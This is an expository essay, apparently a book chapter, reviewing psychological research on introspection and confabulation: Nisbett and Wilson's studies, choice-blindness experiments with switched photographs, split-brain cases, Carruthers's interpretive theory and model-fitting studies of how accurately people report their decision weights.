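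Sometimes people do not notice that their minds have changed. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students discussed whether to bus children to racially integrate schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the experimenters and argued persuasively against the others. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked them to recall the opinions they had given a week or two earlier, and warned that the answers would be checked. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along.

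Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own small studies, in which people had less reason to protect their self-esteem. They had 81 male students memorise a list of word pairs, eight of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, should make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost all the students still remembered almost all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect.

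In another study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected them, nearly all of them denied it. In a study using four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer those on the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

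Students in a third study reversed cause and effect. They watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, but most students who saw the warm version rated them attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected these ratings, and said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

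### Influences that people imagined

People also reported influences that the experimenters could not detect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The average emotional impact of the two versions differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

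It is unlikely that the average stayed the same because a description moved some readers more and others less. If 86 per cent of readers had really felt a greater impact, the average should have risen, unless the increases were too small for the scale to pick up.

In a similar study, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said that it had lowered at least one of them. Other students watched the film out of focus. This did not lower their ratings either, and only 27 per cent mistakenly said that it had.

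### What a difference between groups can prove

The word-pair figures don't show which students the pairs influenced. Suppose 100 students memorise the pairs and 20 of them answer "Tide". If 10 in 100 give that answer without the pairs, about 10 of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, and the pairs made the difference for the other 10. A student who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it could therefore be right.

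Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced, and called the result an awareness ratio. If 5 students in the example reported an influence, the ratio would be 5 divided by 10, or 50 per cent. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported an influence that some students had experienced, and for others many more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one. Even a ratio of 100 per cent would not have shown that students were accurate, because the 10 who reported an influence might not have been the 10 who experienced it. With only 81 students and such rare answers, one or two chance answers could also change a ratio greatly.

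A student influenced by the word pairs might still be partly right to cite his mother as a reason. "Ocean–moon" might not have brought Tide to mind if he had never seen the box at home. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the response, so people may have been right to say that something else mattered more.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that people could not have known from memory why they behaved differently from another group. Students naming a detergent did not compare themselves with students who had learned a different list, so they had no comparison to remember. Only someone who sees the results for both groups can make that comparison. This is a good reason not to expect correct answers, but it does not explain why people confidently denied the influence instead of saying they had no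 idea.

These studies also cannot show how often people are wrong about what influences them in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They add that they were bad at choosing them, since most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect influenced people. They had been guessing from general beliefs about what influences people, as they say their participants did.

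### Why it matters that observers give the same answers

If a guest says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people enjoy parties. He then needs only to check that his worst enemies were not there. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who was not at the party should be able to explain the guest's enjoyment about as well as the guest can.

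Nisbett and his student Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of the application differed in whether the applicant was physically attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and only some readers expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each of these five factors had affected each judgement. Other women, the observers, never saw the application. They said how they thought knowing that someone was attractive, for example, would affect how much they liked her.

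The experimenters worked out each factor's actual effect by comparing the average judgements of readers who had come across it with those of readers who had not. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
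| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson think this is because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence, such as a good academic record. For the other judgements, readers and observers were about equally inaccurate.

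The shared mistakes are better evidence of inference than the shared correct answers. Two groups can reach the same correct answer by different methods, but if they make the same mistake, it probably has a common source. Readers and observers gave similar wrong answers about what influenced liking for the applicant, and the observers could not have got theirs by remembering how they judged the applicant. The simplest explanation is that both groups relied on the same general beliefs. This is the main argument for self/other parity about causes, the view that people find out why they judged or acted as they did by the same kind of inference they use for others.

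Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows his own sensations, what he is paying attention to and what he plans to do, and that this can help him to explain himself. A man who knows that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers may explain his bad mood better than an observer could. But they propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. If a stranger punches a man and walks away, the man can say why he dislikes the stranger, but so can anyone else. By this standard, his answer does not show whether he is aware of the reason.

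Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that comparing participants with observers is a confounded test, because their answers could be similar for more than one reason. For example, an observer might imagine meeting an attractive applicant and notice how she reacts, or remember how she reacted to attractive people in the past. Her prediction would then depend partly on introspection, so its agreement with a reader's report would not show that the reader had not introspected.

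In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's position could not be falsified as stated. If wrong reports show that people lack access and right ones are only lucky guesses, no report can count against the theory. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, because the theory would be weakened if people regularly explained their own behavior better than observers did. Even then, Nisbett and Wilson could attribute some of the advantage to people's private knowledge of their sensations and plans.

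Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes.

Each of the original correlations compares averages for only five factors. With so few, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.88 before researchers treat it as reliably different from zero, so the low figures for liking, sympathy and flexibility are too imprecise to show that readers had no insight. Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose that spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her equally less, and that every reader knows and reports how it affected their own judgment. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An observer who guesses that spilled coffee makes no difference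 will match the average effect perfectly without knowing how it affected any individual reader.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) cite three later studies in which people's own reports were more predictive than observers' reports, by Wright and Rip (1981), Gavanski and Hoffman (1987) and Peter White (1989). White had also criticised the methods of the original studies. Newell and Shanks conclude that it is far too strong to say that observers can do just as well. The three studies are the most direct evidence against strict parity, but they do not establish that people observe causes at work in their minds. People may do better because they know their own tastes and what they were attending to.

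Researchers have been slower to follow up the original demonstrations. Wilson and Nisbett published a fuller account of four experiments in 1978, again concluding that people's reports were highly inaccurate, but this was not an independent replication. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet said that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. In their own research, they secretly switched people's choices and then asked them to explain those choices.

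### Whether the questions gave memory a chance

In a 1966 experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They first gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks cause these symptoms too, so Nisbett and Schachter expected these people to blame the pill and tolerate more shock. They accepted four times as much current as people who had no such pill to blame. But when the experimenters asked why they had taken more than average, they typically said they didn't know, or guessed that they had got used to shocks while building radios as teenagers. Only 3 of 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill.

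Ericsson and Simon doubt that this question asked people to remember anything. The experimenter pointed out that the person had taken an unusual amount of shock, then asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" A guess about old radios is a reasonable answer to that question. Ericsson and Simon would have asked people to recall, right afterwards, what they were thinking during particular shocks.

They make a similar complaint about delay. People can report what they are attending to, but a few seconds of demanding activity can push it out of short-term memory. They must then search long-term memory, which takes effort, and may find it easier to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson say that experimenters usually asked immediately, often within seconds, but even that delay could be too long if people were doing something else during it.

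Ericsson and Simon also noticed that, in Maier's results, people who said the pendulum idea came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. They conclude that some people recognised the solution so directly that no intermediate step stayed in memory. This helps explain who forgot the real hint. The people who credited the useless one were probably inferring its influence, as Nisbett and Wilson say.

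The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often invent explanations when they remember nothing to report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate. They mention interrupting people in the middle of a process, warning them to pay attention to it or coaching them in introspection, but call such procedures "ecologically meaningless" because nothing like them happens in everyday life. That is a fair reason to set these methods aside when deciding whether to trust ordinary explanations, but a poor one when investigating what introspection can do.

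Adair and Spinner also criticise the questions, arguing that the results do not hold up once demand characteristics are taken into account. These are cues in an experiment that suggest how a participant ought to respond. For instance, an experimenter who apologises for a noise and asks participants whether it affected their ratings suggests that it might have. A shopper who has just praised the knit of her stockings may feel foolish agreeing that she chose them because they were on the right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that both kinds of pressure could have affected some of their results.

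### What the stockings show

Newell and Shanks argue that the interviewer asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. People usually look at a row of objects from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". No pair is worse than the one before it, so she prefers each in turn and ends up with the fourth, on the far right, without ever caring where it is. Her rule is about quality, so she is right to say that quality decided her choice and to deny that position did. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced that person.

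Smith and Miller first made this argument, and Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that the shoppers might be "shopping around" and holding off on choosing the pairs they saw first. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so the study cannot show that they were unaware of doing so.

In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, a philosopher asks why none of the shoppers reported this rule if they were following it. They said instead, falsely, that their pair was better than the others. They would presumably also have said that they would have chosen the same pair if it had been at the left-hand end of the table, and most of them would probably have been wrong. So even if position is only an indirect cause, the shoppers misunderstood what their choice depended on.

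The same philosopher also defends introspection in another way. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case is like judging colour vision in the dark. People may report their reasons very well when they have some, and guess only when they look for a reason and find none. This is plausible for the stockings but less so for the teacher with the accent, whose manner gave students an obvious reason to dislike him. Testing the idea would require people who have a reason and an experimenter who knows what it is. The philosopher finds it hard to see how to arrange this, but researchers have since come close by fitting mathematical models to people's choices, and they found that people's reports were fairly accurate.

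*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics draw the wrong conclusion from the stockings experiment. It says they confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, when only the process is a proper target of introspection. It says they also confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. On this view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and deciding between them, but then reason incorrectly about why she made that choice.

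Separating these abilities is useful, and the stocking study does not test whether people can follow a decision while they are making it. But this defence relies on narrowing what introspection is supposed to reveal. When people ask a friend why she took a job, they want to know what led her to take it. If introspection does not reveal such causes, its reliability about other things is no reason to believe her answer.

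Newell and Shanks use their criticisms to argue more broadly that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas of research they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They agree that the strength of such evidence depends on how well studies measure what people can report, but think the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes use information without being able to report doing so. So even if Nisbett and Wilson's sweeping conclusion is wrong, people may still be unable to identify every influence on a choice.

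### How much access people think they have

Nisbett and Wilson assumed that their findings would surprise people. The philosopher Peter Carruthers went further, suggesting that people everywhere believe the mind is transparent to itself. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, tested this belief in a series of surveys. They asked 32 students whether John could be deciding to go outside without knowing it, even though he was paying close attention to his thoughts and feelings. They also asked whether he could be deciding to go without knowing why. Across this and three similar scenarios, average agreement was 4.09 out of 7 that a person could fail to know what was in his own mind, and 5.34 that he could fail to know why. People apparently find it easy to accept that someone might not know why he made a decision.

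People still expect that they will usually know what caused their decisions. In a second survey, 99 students rated how much they agreed that they could usually see what led them to a decision if they paid attention. Average agreement was 5.47 out of 7, compared with 4.69 for a similar statement about urges.

Kozuch and Nichols then described the original experiments to other students, without saying what the participants had reported. The students tended not to expect people to realise that "ocean–moon" had made them think of Tide (an average of 3.19 out of 7), but they did expect people in the shock experiment to know that they had blamed the pill for their symptoms (5.23). Only 3 of the 12 people whom Nisbett and Schachter interviewed had said so. This comparison exaggerates the students' mistake if some of the others did blame the pill and then forgot. The averages also leave out the half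 of the students who failed to show that they understood the experiment. Those who passed had just explained why the pill should work, which may have made the reasoning seem more obvious to them than it was to the participants at the time.

People seem to expect more introspective access to an influence when it looks like a reason. In another survey, Kozuch and Nichols described players who gave away more money in a game when the top of the screen had either a webcam or a drawing of an eye. Only the webcam gives players a reason to be generous, since someone may be watching through it. Respondents were more inclined to think that players would know about the webcam's effect than the drawing's, by 3.91 to 2.71 on a six-point scale.

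Plausible but mistaken explanations can last a long time. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who thinks stress keeps him awake. Whenever he cannot sleep, he can find something stressful to blame. If he sleeps well during the most stressful week of the year, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

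## People who explain choices they did not make

To show that one person's explanation of a particular choice is false, an experimenter has to know that the stated reason cannot be the real one. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden did this with a card trick. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people gave reasons. If they believed what they said, they were confabulating, which means making up an explanation without knowing it.

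### A switched photograph

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. Each person made 15 choices and explained six of them. For these explanations, the experimenter lowered both cards face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and say why they had chosen that face. In three of the six cases, he had hidden a card showing the other face behind the chosen one. He slid the hidden card across while his sleeve covered the original, and about two seconds later the participant was holding the face they had rejected.

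Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Afterwards the experimenters asked them increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and invited anyone who now remembered something odd to pick out the switched photographs. Including these late detections, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the switches.

People noticed the switch more often when they could take their time. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, put total detection at 20 per cent for people who had two or five seconds to look and 36 per cent for those who had as long as they liked. People who catch one switch will probably watch for the next, and excluding the trials after a first detection lowers the figures to about 17 and 28 per cent. Whether the two women looked alike made no reliable difference.

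Of the participants who noticed no switch, 84 per cent said they would have noticed one if the experimenter had tried it.

The trick also works outside the laboratory. Johansson and colleagues describe a study in which supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, then tried it again and explained their preference. The researchers had secretly swapped the contents of the containers. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and fewer than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

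### Reasons for the wrong face

Some participants mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, so it cannot have been their real reason. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others mentioned a feature that only the face they had chosen had, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues put an explanation in either group only if all three raters agreed. A reason such as "she has a nice face" would have suited both women, so nobody can tell whether it came from the real choice or was made up on the spot.

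The raters also scored each explanation for emotion, detail and certainty, and the false explanations scored about the same as the ordinary ones. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but still in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

Johansson and colleagues then searched harder, using 391 explanations from 80 new participants, 163 of them for switches the participants had not noticed. They counted pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and words of doubt such as "perhaps", and tried measures that other researchers use to detect lies. They also used a computer to compare the explanations' overall meaning, based on which words tend to occur together in Swedish.

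They found two small differences, both in explanations that lasted up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words about real choices and 7.8 per cent of the words after a switch, and people used slightly more positive adjectives about real choices. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and comparing more than 30 measures should produce a few differences like these by chance. The same word counts showed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

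The researchers had expected huge differences but found little. Perhaps this is because people make up reasons for their real choices too. But the wording of an explanation may reveal little about how it was produced. Johansson and colleagues note that, from words alone, untrained people do no better than chance at telling lies from truths, and specially designed software is right only 60 to 65 per cent of the time. Lying and telling the truth are different activities, so two explanations can sound alike even if they were produced in different ways.

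### Guiding people back to the choice

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that participants in these experiments never thought back to their choice. They may have just described the photograph in their hands because an experimenter was waiting for reasons. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 students and added an elicitation interview, a recall technique that the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed.

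Each student made 15 choices, and the experimenter switched the photographs after three of them. After two of the switches, the student answered the usual question. After the other switch, the photograph stayed face down while the interviewer asked her to return to the moment of choosing and hear the question again. The interviewer also asked her to see the two faces again and say where they were and how large. The interviewer then went through the choice in stages, asking what she looked at first, what happened next and how she knew that she had decided. The interviewer never asked why, and brought her back to the moment whenever she began to generalise or justify herself. The student turned the photograph over only at the end, after 17 to 45 minutes.

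Students detected 80 per cent of the switches after an interview and 33 per cent without one. These figures include switches they recognised only after hearing about the trick. Students noticed 32 per cent of the switches as soon as they saw the photograph after an interview, compared with 10 per cent without one, which is still a large difference.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if someone guides them. The interviews produced an average of about 2,900 words of description for choices that had taken about three seconds. Some students said they had laid one face over the other in their minds, like a tracing. Others said they had imagined meeting the women and talking to them.

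But a student can catch the switch without knowing anything about how she decided, because she only has to remember which face she pointed to. The interviewer had repeatedly asked her to picture both faces, which helps her recognise them later, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves credit this repeated recall for the rise in detection. Remembering the moment of choice accurately does not show that the students' descriptions of choosing were reliable, though Petitmengin and colleagues argue that it does. A witness can pick the right man out of a line-up and still be wrong about what first made her look at him.

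The interviews give some support to this reading. Seven of the eight students who immediately noticed the switch had described keeping a picture of one face in mind while they looked at the other. Those who never noticed had described choosing by the feeling each face gave them, and most of their accounts were also rich and coherent. Detection seems to have depended on how well a student remembered the face rather than how well she described her decision. The interviewers also knew which photographs were false, but the researchers checked that they gave no hints about the faces.

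An interview of the same length with questions about the faces but not the choice would help to separate the two explanations. Eye-tracking would test the descriptions more directly. As Petitmengin and colleagues suggest, it could show whether a student who says she looked at the face on the left first really did.

Even if the interview improved only memory, that improvement means many people who explained the wrong photograph in the original experiment probably still had a usable memory of the right one but didn't consult it.

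### Noticing a switch and saying nothing

In a 2006 commentary on the Lund experiments, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants might suspect a switch but not like to say so. Johansson and colleagues replied that they had tested nearly 500 people by then and many were utterly surprised to learn about the trick.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, investigated this by measuring people's pupils, which widen in surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people each made 30 choices between two colour photographs on a computer. On eight occasions the screen then showed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, then explained their choice aloud. At the end they looked through all the pairs and picked out those they thought the researchers had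 switched.

People mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they correctly picked out 115 of the 138 they had not mentioned, and on average they wrongly picked out less than one pair each. Their pupils widened more after a switch than after an ordinary choice, whether or not they mentioned it. Ten people never mentioned a switch. Nine of them said they had taken the wrong photographs to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they are right about what they noticed, they knowingly went along with the switches rather than confabulating. Grassi and colleagues conclude that up to 80 per cent of their participants noticed switches without reporting them.

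The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women. They mentioned 60 per cent of the switches, but afterwards picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even for switches that they neither mentioned nor picked out later. Perhaps they noticed these switches and then forgot the faces, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. But their pupils may also have widened without their realising that anything was wrong. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found similar widening in 2023 and concluded that their participants were unaware of the switches.

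It is also unclear how far the computer results apply to the card trick. Several participants who saw the wrong picture on the screen supposed that they had pressed the wrong key. Participants in the card trick pressed no keys, so they could not explain a switch this way. Before the researchers explained anything, 30 of the 41 people in the first computer experiment said that the pictures had changed. In the 2005 card experiment, when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, participants' answers revealed only one switch that they had not already mentioned.

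Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that participants continued to miss false outcomes even after the experimenters had told them to watch for switches. Reluctance to speak up is a poor explanation for these misses. People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through a wrong action. They seem to have relied partly on their memory of what they did, even when it conflicted with their preference.

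Choice blindness is probably real, but less common than the 2005 figures suggest. It also seems to depend on the options being easy to forget and the choice mattering little. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85 per cent of the switches.

### Patients who deny or explain away what is wrong

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the operation, what the patient sees on one side of centre reaches only the opposite half of the brain. Each half also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech.

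In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

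P.S. could not mention the snow, because the half of his brain that controlled his speech had received no information about it. He could have said he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a system that makes up a story to fit whatever the person finds himself doing.

This case is unusually clear because the experimenters knew the real cause and knew that P.S. could not report it. But it tells us little about people whose brains are intact, because a surgeon had cut the route by which the information would have travelled. A healthy person who pointed to a shovel after seeing snow would probably say that the snow was the reason.

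Other patients deny that they are ill. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that it works. When asked to raise it, they may say that they already have, or that their arthritis is bad today. More rarely, people who have lost their sight through damage to the brain's visual areas claim that they can still see, and blame the lighting when they walk into furniture.

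Denial of paralysis is not strictly an error of introspection, because whether an arm can move is a fact about the body. Denial of blindness comes closer, but the error is hard to identify. The patient may have no visual experience and wrongly believe that she does. Or she may mistake vivid mental images for sight, in which case she is right that she has a visual experience but wrong about its source.

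Many people with a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed. Those who deny the paralysis have often lost something else, such as feeling in the limb or the ability to correct a false belief. This suggests that healthy people have ways of catching such mistakes that these patients lack.

Strange behaviour doesn't always lead to a false explanation, either. Moore and Haggard describe a patient with damage to the frontal lobes who peeled and ate an apple that his examiner had left on the desk. He admitted that he had just eaten and that the apple probably belonged to the examiner. When the examiner asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here." Moore and Haggard treat this answer as a rationalisation after the event, but it may have been quite accurate.

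Evidence from a few patients is enough to show that a person can give a fluent, sincere explanation with no information about the real cause and notice nothing wrong, but not that healthy people's explanations arise in the same way.

### Whether people interpret their own beliefs and desires

Carruthers thinks that confabulation reveals how self-knowledge normally works. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have to infer even their own current beliefs, desires and decisions. The mind has a system for working out what other people think, and Carruthers says that people use the same system on themselves. The system can draw on anything they see, hear, feel or imagine, including words they say in their heads. But beliefs and decisions are not sensory, so people can learn about them only by interpreting this evidence.

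Suppose a woman says silently to herself, "I'll call my sister." Carruthers accepts that she knows directly that these words went through her head. But the words could express a decision, a vague wish or a line she is rehearsing. On his view, she interprets them as a decision so quickly that she doesn't notice doing it, just as she wouldn't if a friend had said them aloud. She usually understands herself better than a friend would, because she can also draw on her mental images, her feelings and her memories of the day. Carruthers can therefore accept the studies in which people explained their own judgements better than observers did, since he thinks people use the same method as observers but have more evidence.

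Confabulation supports his case because it seems to feel like ordinary self-knowledge. If people had direct access to their decisions and interpreted themselves only when that access failed, we might expect them to notice the difference. P.S. apparently didn't, and neither did many of the people who gave reasons for picking a photograph they hadn't picked.

Vogel adds evidence from brain scans. When people explained choices they had not made, they showed activity in areas used to work out what others are thinking. Carruthers would predict this, but so would someone who thinks that people interpret themselves only when they lack direct knowledge. These areas are also active in other tasks, so the overlap is only suggestive.

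The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a view of this second kind. They think people have a simple mechanism for detecting their own beliefs and desires, and explain where these came from by interpretation. Most experiments on confabulation ask people why they did something, so the errors they find are not evidence against this mechanism. Even the woman with the wrong photograph is mistaken about a choice she made a few seconds ago, and may be right about what she likes now. Johansson and colleagues found that switching the photographs can change people's later preferences, so she may have started to like the face in her hand.

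Moore and Haggard similarly distinguish knowing what one is about to do from knowing why. They cite a study in which researchers passed a weak electric current through a motor area of patients' brains. The patients reported an urge to make a particular movement, and when the current was stronger they made it. They cannot have inferred the urge from watching themselves move. Carruthers could reply that an urge is a feeling, and that he never denied that people have access to their feelings.

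A harder problem for Carruthers is how often people confabulate. False explanations show that a fallible process can run without the speaker noticing, but they don't show that it produces every explanation. A cashier who accepts a forged banknote can't always tell forged notes from real ones, but her mistake doesn't show how many of the notes in her till are forged. Johansson and colleagues claim only that introspection about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulation. In their experiment, as with the identical stockings, people had no true reason to give, which must be rare in everyday life.

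Carruthers could answer that if people cannot tell interpretation from direct access, it is simpler to suppose that they always interpret. That would be a fair reason to prefer his theory if nobody could tell the two apart. But experimenters may be able to, by comparing people's explanations of choices that nobody has tampered with to the guesses of well-informed observers.

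## Comparing people's accounts of their choices with models fitted to those choices

To test how well people explain choices that nobody has tampered with, an experimenter needs a way to learn the real reasons without relying on those explanations. One way is to have a person make many choices between options whose features vary, and work out from the pattern how much each feature mattered to her. The experimenter can then ask her how much each feature mattered and compare the answers.

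### How a model recovers what mattered

Suppose a woman is choosing between two homes to rent. They differ in three attributes, each scored from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best). The last row gives the weight she puts on each attribute. The experimenter doesn't know these weights.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Home B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Her weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

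The standard model multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Home A comes to 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.88, and home B to 0.36 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.75, so she should lean towards A. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model turns the difference into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the totals for the two options, and β is higher the more reliably she picks the option with the higher total. If β is 5, she has a 66 per cent chance of choosing A.

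The experimenter sees only that she chose A, and has to infer her weights from that. If they were 0.3 for size, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.2 for quiet, the totals would be 0.52 and 1.05, and she would have had only a 7 per cent chance of choosing A. Her choice is therefore about ten times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second. Many other sets would also predict A, so a single choice reveals little. After 100 choices between different homes, a computer can estimate her weights fairly closely.

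She may use a shortcut instead of the full calculation. She might go by size alone and choose A. She might count every attribute she cares about equally, in which case B wins by 1.9 to 1.5. Or she might consider only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much, so that A earns the full 0.9 for size and B earns 0.3 + 0.2 for the kitchen and quiet. She could also combine this better-or-worse comparison with either of the other two shortcuts, which makes six methods including the full calculation. A computer can estimate how probable each method is, given her choices.

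Earlier researchers had allowed for only one way of deciding. In the studies that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, people made a long series of judgements and then said how heavily they had weighted each cue. The researchers compared these answers with weights from a linear regression, which assumes that everyone multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. But someone choosing between two homes who notices only which is larger will be as keen on a slightly larger home as on a much larger one. A model based on the size of the difference will get some of her choices wrong, and researchers who rely on it may then judge a correct report to be mistaken.

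### What people knew about their own choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted all six methods to each person's choices. Their five studies included 1,144 deciders and observers. The 723 deciders each made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes. In another they were real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Only 40 per cent of the deciders seemed to use the full calculation that earlier researchers had assumed.

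Afterwards the deciders read plain descriptions of the three shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done. They also rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films.

About half of the people choosing homes had used just one attribute, so they only had to remember which one. When the researchers left these people out, the averages fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People might also score well just by knowing what they had ignored, such as the size of the garden, but leaving out attributes that people said they had given almost no weight made little further difference.

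People were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly said whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with the one in six who would be right by chance. Some of the others may also have been right, because the researchers' procedure identified the shortcuts correctly only 80 to 90 per cent of the time when they tested it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew.

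Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that might explain the differences, including attention, reasoning ability and how introspective people considered themselves to be, but none reliably did. People who feel that they understand their own choices are apparently no more likely to be right about them.

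Specialists expected people to do worse than they did. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. However, the experts' average prediction for the choice of method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

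### Whether they knew it by introspection

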